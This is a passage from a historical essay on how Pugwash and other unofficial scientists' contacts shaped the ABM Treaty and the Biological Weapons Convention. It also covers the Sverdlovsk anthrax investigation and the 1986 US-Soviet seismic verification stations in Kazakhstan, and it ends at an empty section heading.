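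A simple calculation, not taken from the scientists' papers, illustrates the first effect. If a defence stops a share *p* of incoming warheads, an attacker who wants *k* of them to arrive must launch *k*/(1 − *p*). For 100 warheads to get through a defence that stops half, the attacker must launch 200. But the attacker does not know *p*, and a cautious planner will assume that the defence works well. The table shows what happens if it actually stops only 20 per cent.

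| Share the attacker expects the defence to stop | Warheads launched so that 100 arrive | Warheads that arrive if the defence stops 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 125 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 160 |
| 80% | 500 | 400 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 800 |

With no defence, 100 would have arrived. A country that builds a poor defence and persuades its enemy that it is good can therefore end up worse off than before.

The formula assumes that the defence stops the same share of warheads however many come. A real defence has a limited number of interceptors, which is why it is dangerous in a crisis. Suppose a country has 100 interceptors and each can destroy one warhead. If the enemy launches 1,000 warheads, 900 get through. If the country strikes first and leaves the enemy only 120 to launch, 20 get through, and a reckless leader might think that a tolerable risk.

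Like Brennan's scheme for mobile missiles, the argument does not depend on secret figures. Secrecy was more of an obstacle at home. Gell-Mann also wrote a report on the subject, but it was so highly classified that very few people read it. He had assumed that the important people in government had plenty of clearances, so the classification would not matter.

### "Completely crazy"

The Udaipur conference ran from 27 January to 1 February 1964 in a former palace on a lake island. It had 56 participants from 25 countries, according to Pugwash's April newsletter (1964). Gell-Mann, in *Pugwash meeting in India*, remembered it as an "informal negotiating forum" attended by American officials and by others who had left the government only days before. His co-author Jack Ruina had run the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency and may still have been running it. Gell-Mann also names a third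 author, the economist Carl Kaysen, who had just stepped down as McGeorge Bundy's deputy at the White House.

Pugwash had already touched on missile defence. The proceedings of its Dubrovnik conference, held four months earlier, include a background paper by Matthew Meselson on how missile defence might affect international relations (Pugwash 1963).

Out of courtesy, the authors showed their paper to the Soviet delegation before circulating it, and the two groups met over breakfast the next morning. Gell-Mann recalled in *Meeting Millionshchikov* that the head of the delegation, Mikhail Millionshchikov, quoted Niels Bohr's remark that in the present state of physics a correct theory had to be crazy. The paper met this requirement, Millionshchikov said, because it was "completely crazy". He said that people in Moscow came up to him and asked how Soviet science could protect them from American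 missiles, and that if the government refused to defend them, it "would not receive a single vote at the next election". The Americans, who knew what Soviet elections were like, tried not to laugh.

The conference's public statement did not mention missile defence, but it recommended a "nuclear umbrella", a small force of missiles that each superpower would keep while giving up its other weapons.

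That summer Gell-Mann attended a physics conference at Dubna, near Moscow. He was working alone in the cafeteria when he noticed a portly man going from table to table, evidently looking for someone. It was Millionshchikov, who had no role at the conference. In Gell-Mann's account, *Millionshchikov's message to me*, Millionshchikov asked whether Gell-Mann remembered the paper and what he had said about it. Then he said, "Well, it's not so crazy", got up and left. Gell-Mann thought he had made the trip only to deliver this message.

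Gell-Mann recounts in *A meeting in Moscow* that Kaysen, Paul Doty and George Kistiakowsky, who had once doubted the value of Pugwash, later discussed the matter in Moscow with a group of senior Soviet science officials. He believed that the idea of banning large defences around cities then "caught hold a little bit in both governments" (*Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*).

The Dubna story is the most vivid evidence that the idea passed between the two sides, but it relies on Gell-Mann's memory more than thirty years later. He dated the Glassboro summit to 1965, two years too early, so his order of events is unreliable. Even a perfect memory of the conversation would not explain why Millionshchikov changed his mind, because Millionshchikov did not tell him. Millionshchikov may have found the argument convincing once he thought it over, or someone above him may have given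 him permission to say he agreed.

### Other routes to Moscow

Soviet officials had also heard the idea from the American government. On 16 January 1964, eleven days before the Udaipur conference opened, William Foster of the American arms-control agency had a long lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's account, quoted by Nazarkin (2021) in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, Foster said both countries could feasibly give up building a major ABM system, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Nazarkin traces the later official negotiations back to consultations that began that year.

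Dobrynin's superiors had therefore probably heard of the proposal before Millionshchikov sat down to breakfast in Udaipur. The scientists may still have made a difference, because a physicist could explain why stopping might be in the Soviet interest, while an ambassador could report that the Americans wanted both sides to stop. But at Dubna, Millionshchikov could have been reacting to either message or both.

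The Soviet government made its own approach two years later. According to Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events*, it told Dobrynin on 18 March 1966 to find out whether the two sides could agree to limit defences as part of a package with limits on offensive missiles. Foster was unenthusiastic about the package. In public, Soviet leaders continued to oppose any limits on defence. Premier Alexei Kosygin did so in June 1967 at Glassboro, New Jersey, when he met President Johnson and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence.

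The idea was already familiar to Kosygin when he refused, because his government had quietly raised the same subject fifteen months earlier. His refusal therefore does not show that three years of unofficial argument had achieved nothing. According to the State Department's history of the period, the Soviets delayed because their leadership wanted to link arms control to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East.

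Andrei Sakharov reached the same conclusion as the Americans while he was still working on new Soviet weapons. In 1967 he sent the Soviet leadership a secret memorandum advising it to accept an American proposal for a moratorium on missile defence. He thought a race in both defensive and offensive weapons would undermine the mutual deterrence that kept the peace, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility*. A letter reproduced in the Sakharov Foundation's *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense* adds that he would have exempted limited defences.

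His letter shows that the argument could convince someone who knew the weapons in detail and had strong professional reasons to build more of them. It is weak evidence for the influence of Pugwash, because he could not attend the conferences. He may have learned the reasoning from colleagues who did, or worked it out himself. There is also no evidence that the leaders acted on his advice.

### Three days in December

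The Soviet-American Disarmament Study group gave the two sides more time to argue than an annual conference could. Doty led the Americans and Millionshchikov the Soviets. The group had trouble meeting at all in the mid-1960s. According to a CIA report circulated with the National Security Council's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), Millionshchikov tried in late 1966 to arrange a Moscow session on missiles but could not get permission. He blamed the fighting in Vietnam. In June 1967, the month of the Glassboro summit, he said the talks were urgent but the way was not yet clear. Approval for a September meeting arrived too late for the Americans to travel. Vladimir Pavlichenko, the aide who had been travelling with Soviet delegations since 1957, said the approval had come "from the top".

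They settled on 28–30 December. Millionshchikov wanted no publicity because he feared China would accuse the Soviet Union of dealing privately with the Americans. Apparently for the same reason, the money was to come from Pugwash funds and not from the Soviet Academy. The White House official who passed on the report took the invitation as a sign of interest but warned that it might be "a fishing expedition" before official talks. An informal CIA comment attached to the report noted that Soviet scientists had generally favoured talks on missile defence throughout 1967, and that some of them had said the Soviet military was their greatest obstacle.

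The declassified copy hides the identity of the CIA's source, but the source knew what Millionshchikov had been writing to his American colleagues. This correspondence was therefore less private than he may have supposed.

On 5 December the Americans prepared with officials from the State Department, the arms-control agency and the Pentagon. *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) records that nearly all the specialists on Russia there thought the most useful result would be to bring the Soviets into official talks. Two days later Doty (1967) sent Millionshchikov a page of questions, including whether the two sides could find acceptable limits on missile defences and how far each could check the other without inspectors. He enclosed copies of an article by Roswell Gilpatric, whose speech American participants had handed out at the London conference in 1962.

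The meeting brought American advisers together with people who ran the Soviet weapons programme. The seven Americans included Jerome Wiesner, Ruina and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. On the Soviet side, the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies Alexander Shchukin, a specialist in radio engineering, as a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons production. A colonel general from the General Staff and a KGB colonel came as observers. The archive identifies another observer, Sokolov, as the first deputy defence minister, but Derek Paul remembered a KGB officer of the same name accompanying Soviet delegations. The observers sat in the back row and did not speak.

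The confidential record, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), shows how the Americans presented the argument. Doty began by saying that his colleagues' views on strategy were close to those of the Johnson administration, but that they would speak as individuals. He said that each side assessed the other's weapons conservatively and often overreacted. Ruina explained that the United States was planning a thin defence against China, which would be useless against a Soviet attack. He added that American opponents of missile defence found it hard to argue their case while the Soviet Union was building its own system.

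Shchukin, a senior manager of Soviet weapons production, asked whether the Americans were saying that missile defence had triggered the development of missiles with several warheads. George Rathjens, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, said yes. He described multiple warheads on submarine-launched and land-based missiles as the American response to ABM, and perhaps an overreaction. This meant that the defence of Moscow was causing the United States to aim more warheads at the Soviet Union, a real example of the argument made at Udaipur.

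The Americans had changed their position too. Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Soviet Foreign Ministry, was pleased to hear them discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, as Soviet proposals had always done. He said this was very different from Udaipur. Wiesner conceded that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to assess the effects of missile defence. Millionshchikov called their new approach a "definite advance". Foster had responded coolly to the same package in 1966.

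Earlier in the same session, Wiesner had connected the argument to the nuclear umbrella, which the Soviet government had long promoted. He had once imagined an umbrella of 100 to 200 rockets on each side, and he said that with forces that small, a defence would be extremely unsettling. By the earlier arithmetic, a side with 100 missiles facing a defence that can stop 80 has only 20 left for retaliation. Soviet delegates who wanted an umbrella therefore had a reason to want thin defences, whatever they thought of American theories.

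The Vietnam War still limited what the group could do. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa called the war a great gulf between the two sides, and Millionshchikov could not imagine an agreement on arms while it continued. But the Soviet agenda for the meeting, which the Americans accepted, included "ways of reducing ABM systems and keeping them thin", an idea Millionshchikov had called crazy less than four years before. The record was made at the time, so it is much better evidence of the change than the story of the Dubna cafeteria.

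### What the treaty allowed

The two governments were about to announce formal talks in August 1968 when Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Richard Nixon's administration took up the negotiations in 1969, with Kissinger as national security adviser. Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation. The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 26 May 1972 (De Tar, *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*). It banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each.

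A hundred interceptors can stop at most a hundred warheads, and each superpower had thousands. On this central point, the treaty matched what the American scientists had wanted. It departed from their advice by letting the Soviet Union keep its system around Moscow. The Udaipur paper had warned specifically about defences around large cities, while Gell-Mann considered a defence of missile bases stabilising. The United States put its one permitted system at a missile base. SALT I, signed the same day, limited missile launchers but not multiple warheads, so the United States could keep the weapons it had developed to overcome missile defences even though the treaty now restricted those defences.

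### How to show that talking mattered

Claims about Pugwash's influence often combine direct effects on policy with effects on the climate of opinion. Pugwash had a direct effect if it led a government to take a particular decision that it would otherwise have taken later or not at all. It changed the climate of opinion if officials and their advisers came to understand and take seriously an argument they had once dismissed. The missile defence case offers good evidence of this change in opinion. By December 1967 the leading Soviet participants were discussing limits on defence as a practical question, with their own military listening. Evidence of a direct effect would have to connect those conversations to a government decision.

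A resemblance between ideas discussed at Pugwash and official proposals is not enough to show that Pugwash influenced governments. In its July 1964 newsletter, Pugwash (1964) stated that there was "little doubt" that its conferences had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal for a minimum deterrent, and pointed to the close match between ideas discussed at Pugwash and at official negotiations in Geneva. But Soviet delegates brought their government's ideas to Pugwash as well as taking other people's ideas home, so the match does not show whether the ideas appeared first at Pugwash or in government. Later tributes do not establish influence either. The American Physical Society (1996) credited the scientists' dialogue with making the first efforts to restrain the arms race credible, and named the ABM Treaty among those efforts.

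Emanuel Adler, a political scientist, made one of the more careful scholarly cases in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). He argued that American strategists and scientists first developed the theory of arms control among themselves, that the American government then adopted it as the basis for negotiation, and that the idea spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the ABM Treaty. On this account, the decisive persuasion took place in Washington, and unofficial meetings were one of the ways the idea reached the Soviet Union. Foster's lunch with Dobrynin fits this account well.

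Bernd Kubbig's *Communicators in the Cold War*, the 1996 study that Lüscher cites on Pavlichenko, gives the go-betweens a larger role. Kubbig treats Pugwash and the study group as political actors in their own right and counts the treaty among their successes. The December meeting is his strongest kind of evidence, because Americans and Soviets revised their positions there in each other's presence.

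In a 1995 article, Matthew Evangelista argued that a centralised state such as the Soviet Union gives outsiders few ways to reach its leaders, but that once an idea reaches them, it can quickly become policy because few institutions can block it. On this view, the American scientists mattered because they helped Soviet colleagues who were already arguing with their own military. The CIA's 1967 comment supports this, although the White House note that circulated the comment described it as very preliminary.

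In his *Commentary* (2020), Evangelista objects to calling Pugwash an "epistemic community", the political scientist Peter Haas's term for a network of professionals who share beliefs about causes and values, and whose expertise governments accept as authoritative. Evangelista points out that scientists disagreed about missile defence. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller took opposite sides, and Bethe's Nobel Prize did not settle the dispute. A Soviet leader who wanted to follow the experts would have had to choose which ones, and money or military advice could easily have determined his choice.

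This leaves room for several explanations in which the scientists played a small part or none.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Documents that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by scientists | Millionshchikov's change of mind; the agenda of December 1967 | His reports to the Soviet Academy and the Central Committee after Udaipur and Dubna |
| Cost | Foster's estimate of at least $15 billion to $20 billion for an American system | Soviet budget papers for the defence of Moscow |
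| Technical failure | Ruina's view that even an advanced system would give no sure protection | Soviet test results and the Military-Industrial Commission's assessments |
| American deployment | A Soviet response that seemed to favour talks after McNamara announced a thin defence in September 1967 | Politburo discussions from that autumn |
| Superpower bargaining | The Soviet package of 1966; American hopes of checking Soviet missiles | Each side's negotiating instructions from 1969 to 1972 |

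Bargaining best explains the treaty's final terms. Nixon's senior officials valued the treaty because it could check the growth of Soviet offensive forces, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. They needed to believe only that the Soviets would make concessions to limit the American defence, not that defences were dangerous in themselves. But bargaining does not explain why Soviet leaders became willing to bargain over limits on defence, when the head of their Pugwash delegation had treated the idea as a joke in 1964.

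The timing is also evidence against American deployment as the original cause. Moscow sent Dobrynin his instruction in March 1966, eighteen months before McNamara's announcement. Soviet leaders may have expected an American system, since Foster had told them what one would cost, but they were not yet reacting to a decision to build it.

The best evidence would therefore be the papers behind that instruction, which should include the drafts, the comments of the foreign and defence ministries, and the Politburo's decision. If an official explained there that defences would lead the Americans to build more warheads, and cited Millionshchikov or the Academy, there would be a strong case that the scientists directly influenced the decision. If officials discussed only the expense of the Moscow system or its failed tests in the drafts, the scientists would have contributed little more than a respectable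 reason for a choice the leadership had made on other grounds.

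## The biological weapons ban and the programme it missed

The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, six weeks before the ABM Treaty. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Pugwash scientists had been discussing such weapons since 1959, and some of them had talked to officials and ministers who shaped the convention. A few months before signing it, the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme.

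### The study group on biological weapons

The British chemist Perry Robinson (1998) gives the fullest account of this work in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime*. He had taken part in it for about thirty years, so he was judging his colleagues and himself. He calls his conclusions tentative, partly because Pugwash's rules still prevented him from revealing who had said what.

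In August 1959, 26 participants from East and West met in Nova Scotia, with Cyrus Eaton's support. They concluded that controlling biological and chemical weapons through inspection seemed "incomparably more difficult" than controlling atomic ones. They recommended instead that every country join the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of such weapons in war, and that governments end secrecy in microbiology and related fields. The Soviet chemist Mikhail Dubinin set an example by giving an estimate of the toxicity of a new class of nerve agents. Western governments were still keeping even the identity of these chemicals secret, and the US Army did not publish its own estimates for about twenty years.

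The idea of trial inspections came from conversations on the beach during the Dubrovnik conference of 1963. The group included Martin Kaplan, a microbiologist at the World Health Organization (WHO), Ivan Málek of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, the Danish biologist Ole Maaløe, and Matthew Meselson of Harvard. Meselson had just visited the arms-control agency of the Western European Union, a defence pact whose inspectors already checked laboratories in its mainland member countries. The group proposed trying similar inspections in a few Western, Eastern and neutral countries. Kaplan, Málek and Maaløe wrote up the proposal with Carl-Göran Hedén of Sweden and John Humphrey of Britain, and in September 1964 Pugwash set up a study group on biological warfare. It met seven times by 1969, with 64 participants from 16 countries.

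The study group also ended the physicists' dominance of the subject. In 1962 a Pugwash working group had declared that the procedures proposed for eliminating nuclear weapons would also be adequate for biological ones, a conclusion that Perry Robinson thinks may astonish readers today.

Czechoslovakia, Sweden, Denmark and Austria showed serious interest in the trial. An official from the Western European Union's agency advised on the questionnaires for laboratories to complete before a visit. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which opened in 1966 with money from the Swedish parliament, took over the project, and Hedén directed trial inspections in several parts of Europe. These inspections could show what a cooperative laboratory would tolerate and what inspectors could learn from its records, but not how well inspectors would do against a government that was hiding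 something. The group's steering committee had no Soviet scientist until 1974, two years after the treaty was signed.

### What reached the two treaties

Perry Robinson traces the group's influence on the biological treaty mainly through two politicians. In May 1967 Henry Kissinger attended another Pugwash workshop in the Czechoslovak town where the biological group was meeting, and Meselson introduced him to the case for controlling these weapons. Kissinger was later the main influence on President Nixon's decision in November 1969 to give up American biological weapons, which made the treaty possible. In London, SIPRI told ministers what it had learned from the trial inspections. One minister, Fred Mulley, took a paper on a separate biological treaty to the cabinet in July 1968.

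Perry Robinson asks whether the convention would have come about without such contacts, but does not answer. Kissinger and Meselson both taught at Harvard, so they hardly needed Pugwash to meet. British Pugwash is less cautious. It says the convention "resulted from close cooperation" between Pugwash, the WHO and a United Nations committee under Solly Zuckerman, but offers no evidence and does not mention Nixon.

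The work on inspection had no visible effect on the treaty. By February 1971, when Pugwash held a symposium on detecting microbes, the negotiating governments were already deciding against any serious verification. The British draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research. According to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text. SIPRI also failed to keep biological and chemical weapons in a single negotiation, although the convention obliged its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons.

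Those negotiations took two decades, and the scientists' work on them achieved more. A second Pugwash group, on chemical weapons, met 25 times between 1974 and 1992, with 312 participants from 38 countries. Its members visited chemical plants in West Germany, the United States, Sweden, Switzerland and East Germany to work out how inspectors could check that a civilian factory was not making weapons. Governments later ran similar trials. With SIPRI, the group also studied the world trade in an industrial chemical that Iraq had bought to make mustard gas. Perry Robinson says this study had "concrete influence" on the treaty's lists of controlled substances.

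The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent international inspectorate, which the biological treaty lacks. Perry Robinson finds it "hard to imagine" that so many years of contact had no effect. He is probably right, but by 1992 members of the national negotiating teams outnumbered everyone else at the workshops, so the group's influence is hard to separate from the negotiators' own work.

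### The secret expansion

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928. Leitenberg, who co-wrote a history of the programme, says the decision to expand it came at the very end of 1971. Once the convention took effect in March 1975, the programme was in breach of it. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, run by the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and by Biopreparat, an organisation that was civilian in name only.

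Leitenberg names three groups as chiefly responsible for keeping the programme going: a few senior scientists in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, a directorate of the General Staff, and senior officials of the Military-Industrial Commission. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek, a former deputy chief of Biopreparat, also lists the Academy among the institutions involved. An online biography, *Yuri Ovchinnikov (biochemist)*, links Ovchinnikov, the Academy's vice-president from 1974 to 1988, to the programme.

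The Academy also organised Soviet participation in Pugwash. Neither Leitenberg nor Perry Robinson says that any Soviet member of the Pugwash groups knew about the programme, and some of the scientists in it did not understand its purpose at first. According to an obituary in The Guardian (2001), Vladimir Pasechnik accepted a laboratory in 1974 with an unlimited budget and 400 staff, supposedly for basic research. He realised that he was working on weapons only once the laboratory was running. A Soviet biologist in his position could have gone to a conference and wrongly assured his Western colleagues, in good faith, that his country was keeping the treaty.

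Soviet scientists could not check what the Americans told them either. If Meselson had truthfully told a Soviet colleague in 1970 that the American programme was over, the colleague could not have confirmed it. For more than a year after Nixon ended the programme, an American double agent kept telling Soviet intelligence that it continued in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year. After interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not influenced the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

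### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million with a military microbiology laboratory. Reports reached the West early in 1980. The Soviet government said people had eaten contaminated meat, while American officials believed the laboratory had released spores into the air. The outbreak became a major part of the Reagan administration's case that Moscow was violating the convention, according to the National Security Archive.

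The CIA brought in Meselson as a consultant in 1980. He recalled in a Statecraft interview, *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, that he found the Soviet explanation of bad meat at least plausible. According to medical textbooks, people fell ill about a week after infection, yet new cases had appeared for six weeks. A cloud of spores would have passed in a day, but bad meat could sit in refrigerators and infect people later. He had noticed that four villages with sick animals lay in a straight line, but thought a road might explain this. He concluded that somebody had to go there and find out.

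Meselson was able to make his request through Pugwash. In Geneva, Kaplan introduced him to Kiril Dumayev, a visiting Soviet official who, as Meselson remembered it, handled chemistry for a "Military Industrial Committee". This was presumably the commission that Leitenberg holds partly responsible for the weapons programme. Dumayev answered "Why not?", but withdrew the offer after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. In July 1986 Kaplan passed a new request to a Soviet ambassador, and within seven weeks Meselson had an invitation to visit Moscow, though not Sverdlovsk. This may be the visit that Vladimir Pavlichenko, the supposed KGB man in the Soviet delegations, claimed to have helped arrange.

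Four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak met Meselson at a Moscow hospital. Meselson (1986), *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*, records their very detailed account. They said that a plant near the city had failed to properly sterilise a 29-ton batch of animal feed, that animals had caught anthrax from it, and that their owners had illegally sold the meat. The doctors showed him autopsy photographs and gave him an official report. Meselson wrote "(how?)" next to one of their estimates and noted that he was not a specialist in the relevant fields. In April 1988 three Soviet doctors gave their account in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, to a total of more than 200 people, including government experts.

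That September, *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) called the Soviet account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. An editorial on the same page said the evidence for the American charges was "largely discredited". Meselson told Statecraft that he should have made clear he was only reporting what the Russians had said, and that many people had taken him for a Soviet apologist. But he had himself called the account plausible. In his defence, his article also announced further joint research on the medical records and the survivors, and he kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk.

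The story was convincing because much of it was true. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, sheep and cattle had died that spring, and the doctors had treated real patients. Foreign experts could compare what they heard with the medical literature, but they had no independent information from Sverdlovsk, where the KGB had confiscated the hospital records.

### The field study

Meselson finally reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and returned in August 1993. His team included the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, who directed the interviews, and Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four doctors he had met in Moscow. The team obtained a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. They interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their relatives, and compared the results with gravestones,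 autopsy notes and hospital lists.

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues then mapped where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty were in a strip about four kilometres long, from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away.

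Nine patients lived and worked outside the affected strip of the city. Five of them had attended classes for army reservists that began on Monday 2 April at a base next to the laboratory. Airport records showed that this was the only day between the reservists' arrival and the first known illness when the wind blew along the strip. Meat sold at markets is unlikely to have caused cases that lined up with the wind.

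| | Soviet account, 1986–1988 | Field study, 1992–1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 96, of whom 64 died | 77 identified, of whom 66 died |
| Cause of the deaths | Eating infected meat | Breathing in spores |
| Origin | Contaminated animal feed | The military laboratory |
| Military sites | No cases among military personnel | Cases among residents of both compounds and among reservists |

The autopsies confirm the result. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* reports that the bodies, from most of the dead, consistently showed signs of inhaled anthrax. Animal experiments published by the 1960s explain the six-week spread of cases, which had misled Meselson in 1980. They had shown that illness could begin many weeks after a single exposure.

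The study proved that the official story was false, but it could not establish what the laboratory had been doing or why the spores escaped, so it did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin said the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause, but the head of his disarmament committee then doubted it. Russia later returned to denying that an offensive programme had ever existed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

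### Writing the rule and checking it

Western governments got their best evidence of the breach from Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. Over the next two years, American and British leaders and officials raised it with the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it, Leitenberg writes. Since these leaders could not get an admission even with a defector's testimony, unofficial scientists can hardly be blamed for failing to get one.

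Scientists on both sides had the knowledge to work out what a treaty should ban. But the side that ran a laboratory controlled the information about whether it was obeying the ban, and the other side needed access, instruments or defectors to find out. Seismographs abroad could detect a nuclear explosion, but no comparable device could show from a distance what a laboratory was growing.

Access worked where Russia allowed it. Western aid to convert Biopreparat's sites to civilian use let outsiders see that the research there had become legitimate. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military biological facilities too, but its negotiators obstructed the talks until they ended in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

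Pugwash's defenders can correctly reply that governments, not scientists, chose to leave inspection out of the treaty. The scientists had been working on inspections since 1964, and the two superpowers deleted the British provisions for them. Perry Robinson remarks that the two governments apparently accepted a treaty without verification "for quite different reasons". The Soviet Union presumably wanted to keep its biological weapons programme hidden.

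The provisions might not have exposed the programme. The trial inspections had relied on willing hosts, and Russia later accepted inspection in principle but prevented it in practice. A Soviet leadership planning to expand its programme might also have refused to sign a treaty with effective inspections. But the West would have learned something from a refusal, and demanding inspection would have been a good test of Soviet intentions, of the kind Walt Rostow had recommended after the 1960 Moscow meeting.

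## Joint measurements and the weapons laboratories, 1986–1995

At Sverdlovsk, Western scientists had to rely on what Soviet doctors told them until they could visit the city. In nuclear testing, that reliance began to end in 1986. Over the next three years, Americans and Soviets put instruments around each other's test sites, measured one nuclear explosion in each country and recorded the radiation from a live Soviet warhead.

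Full-time employees of the weapons laboratories had been almost absent from thirty years of Pugwash meetings, but in 1988 dozens of them began to meet their counterparts. A possible explanation is that laboratory employees took part once their governments ordered or licensed it, and could then do what private scientists could not. The three experiments provide a test of this explanation, because private American scientists arranged two of them and the two governments arranged the other.

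### Stations in Kazakhstan

Evgeny Velikhov arranged the Soviet side of the private experiments. He had succeeded two Pugwash veterans, Lev Artsimovich as head of Soviet fusion research and Mikhail Millionshchikov as a vice-president of the Academy. According to Physics Today, he also chaired the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, a group of mostly senior Academy members formed in spring 1983 after President Reagan's speech on missile defence. Most usefully, he advised Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985.

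In August 1985 Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan declined. In October, at a celebration of Niels Bohr's centenary in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that an outside group might verify that Soviet testing had stopped. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, took up the idea. In January 1986 he wrote to Richard Garwin and the physicist Sidney Drell about placing three seismic stations near a test site in each country. In the letter, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments*, he said that citizens would do what their governments "have been unable to accomplish".

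The governments had come close. In 1979 American negotiators proposed a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviets accepted a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and new American export controls prevented the United States from supplying the equipment.

Velikhov and Adrian DeWind, NRDC's chairman, signed their agreement on 28 May 1986. Six weeks later, seismologists from three American universities were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, the first of three sites around the Soviet test ground near Semipalatinsk. They needed permission from both governments. Cochran told reporters that the US government was neutral and had approved an export licence in record time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification* (1986). Soviet seismologists were due to choose sites in Nevada, but NRDC complained in its *Nuclear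 Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) that the US government would not let them visit the sites unless they also watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of the Reagan administration's preferred measuring method.

The team began with portable seismometers on the surface. For the permanent stations, Soviet crews drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep into granite, where there is less noise from wind and traffic. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes instruments sampled 250 times a second, with Soviet staff living at each station and Americans based at Karkaralinsk. NRDC expected the instruments to detect explosions as small as a few tons at the test site. It estimated the first year's cost at $2.4 million, which it raised from foundations and private donors.

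In 1962 Khrushchev had offered Kennedy two or three unmanned "black boxes" on Soviet territory. Gorbachev was now letting foreigners run the instruments, and asked for no treaty in return. Cochran admitted that the stations were not scientifically essential, because he thought existing ones outside the Soviet Union could already detect small tests. He wanted to show that a test ban could include stations like these.

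### Switched off for the tests

The moratorium ended in early 1987. On 21 February, the Soviets told the Americans at Karkaralinsk to turn off their equipment for at least three days because they were going to conduct a test. They gave this order even though Cochran had asked Gorbachev the week before to let the instruments run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. The Soviets gave the same order before each of the next tests that year, as NRDC's lawyer explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Atomic Test Expected Soon*. When the stations went silent, reporters could tell that a test was coming.

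The stations could still record earthquakes, background noise and distant American tests, which helped seismologists work out how waves travel through the region. In September 1987 the team set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons near the test site, with three American congressmen and several reporters watching. A few days later, Velikhov took the delegation to see the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar, which violated the ABM Treaty. In April 1988, NRDC and the Academy set up three stations around the Nevada test site and held a similar demonstration there.

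The political results came faster than the scientific ones. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station started work, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests for a year. NRDC reported that several moderate members, including Les Aspin, had seen the project as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. The timing and subject of the vote make a connection to the project plausible, though NRDC was reporting on its own success. Negotiators dropped the measure that autumn, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. Von Hippel credits the project with starting the congressional pressure that led to a moratorium on American tests in 1992.

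Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project"), conclude that private organisations can achieve what politicians cannot. They are right about access. The private team reached Kazakhstan two years before the official one, largely because Gorbachev could admit it while needing only an export licence from the Reagan administration. But he would not let the private team measure a Soviet bomb.

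### One signal, two yields

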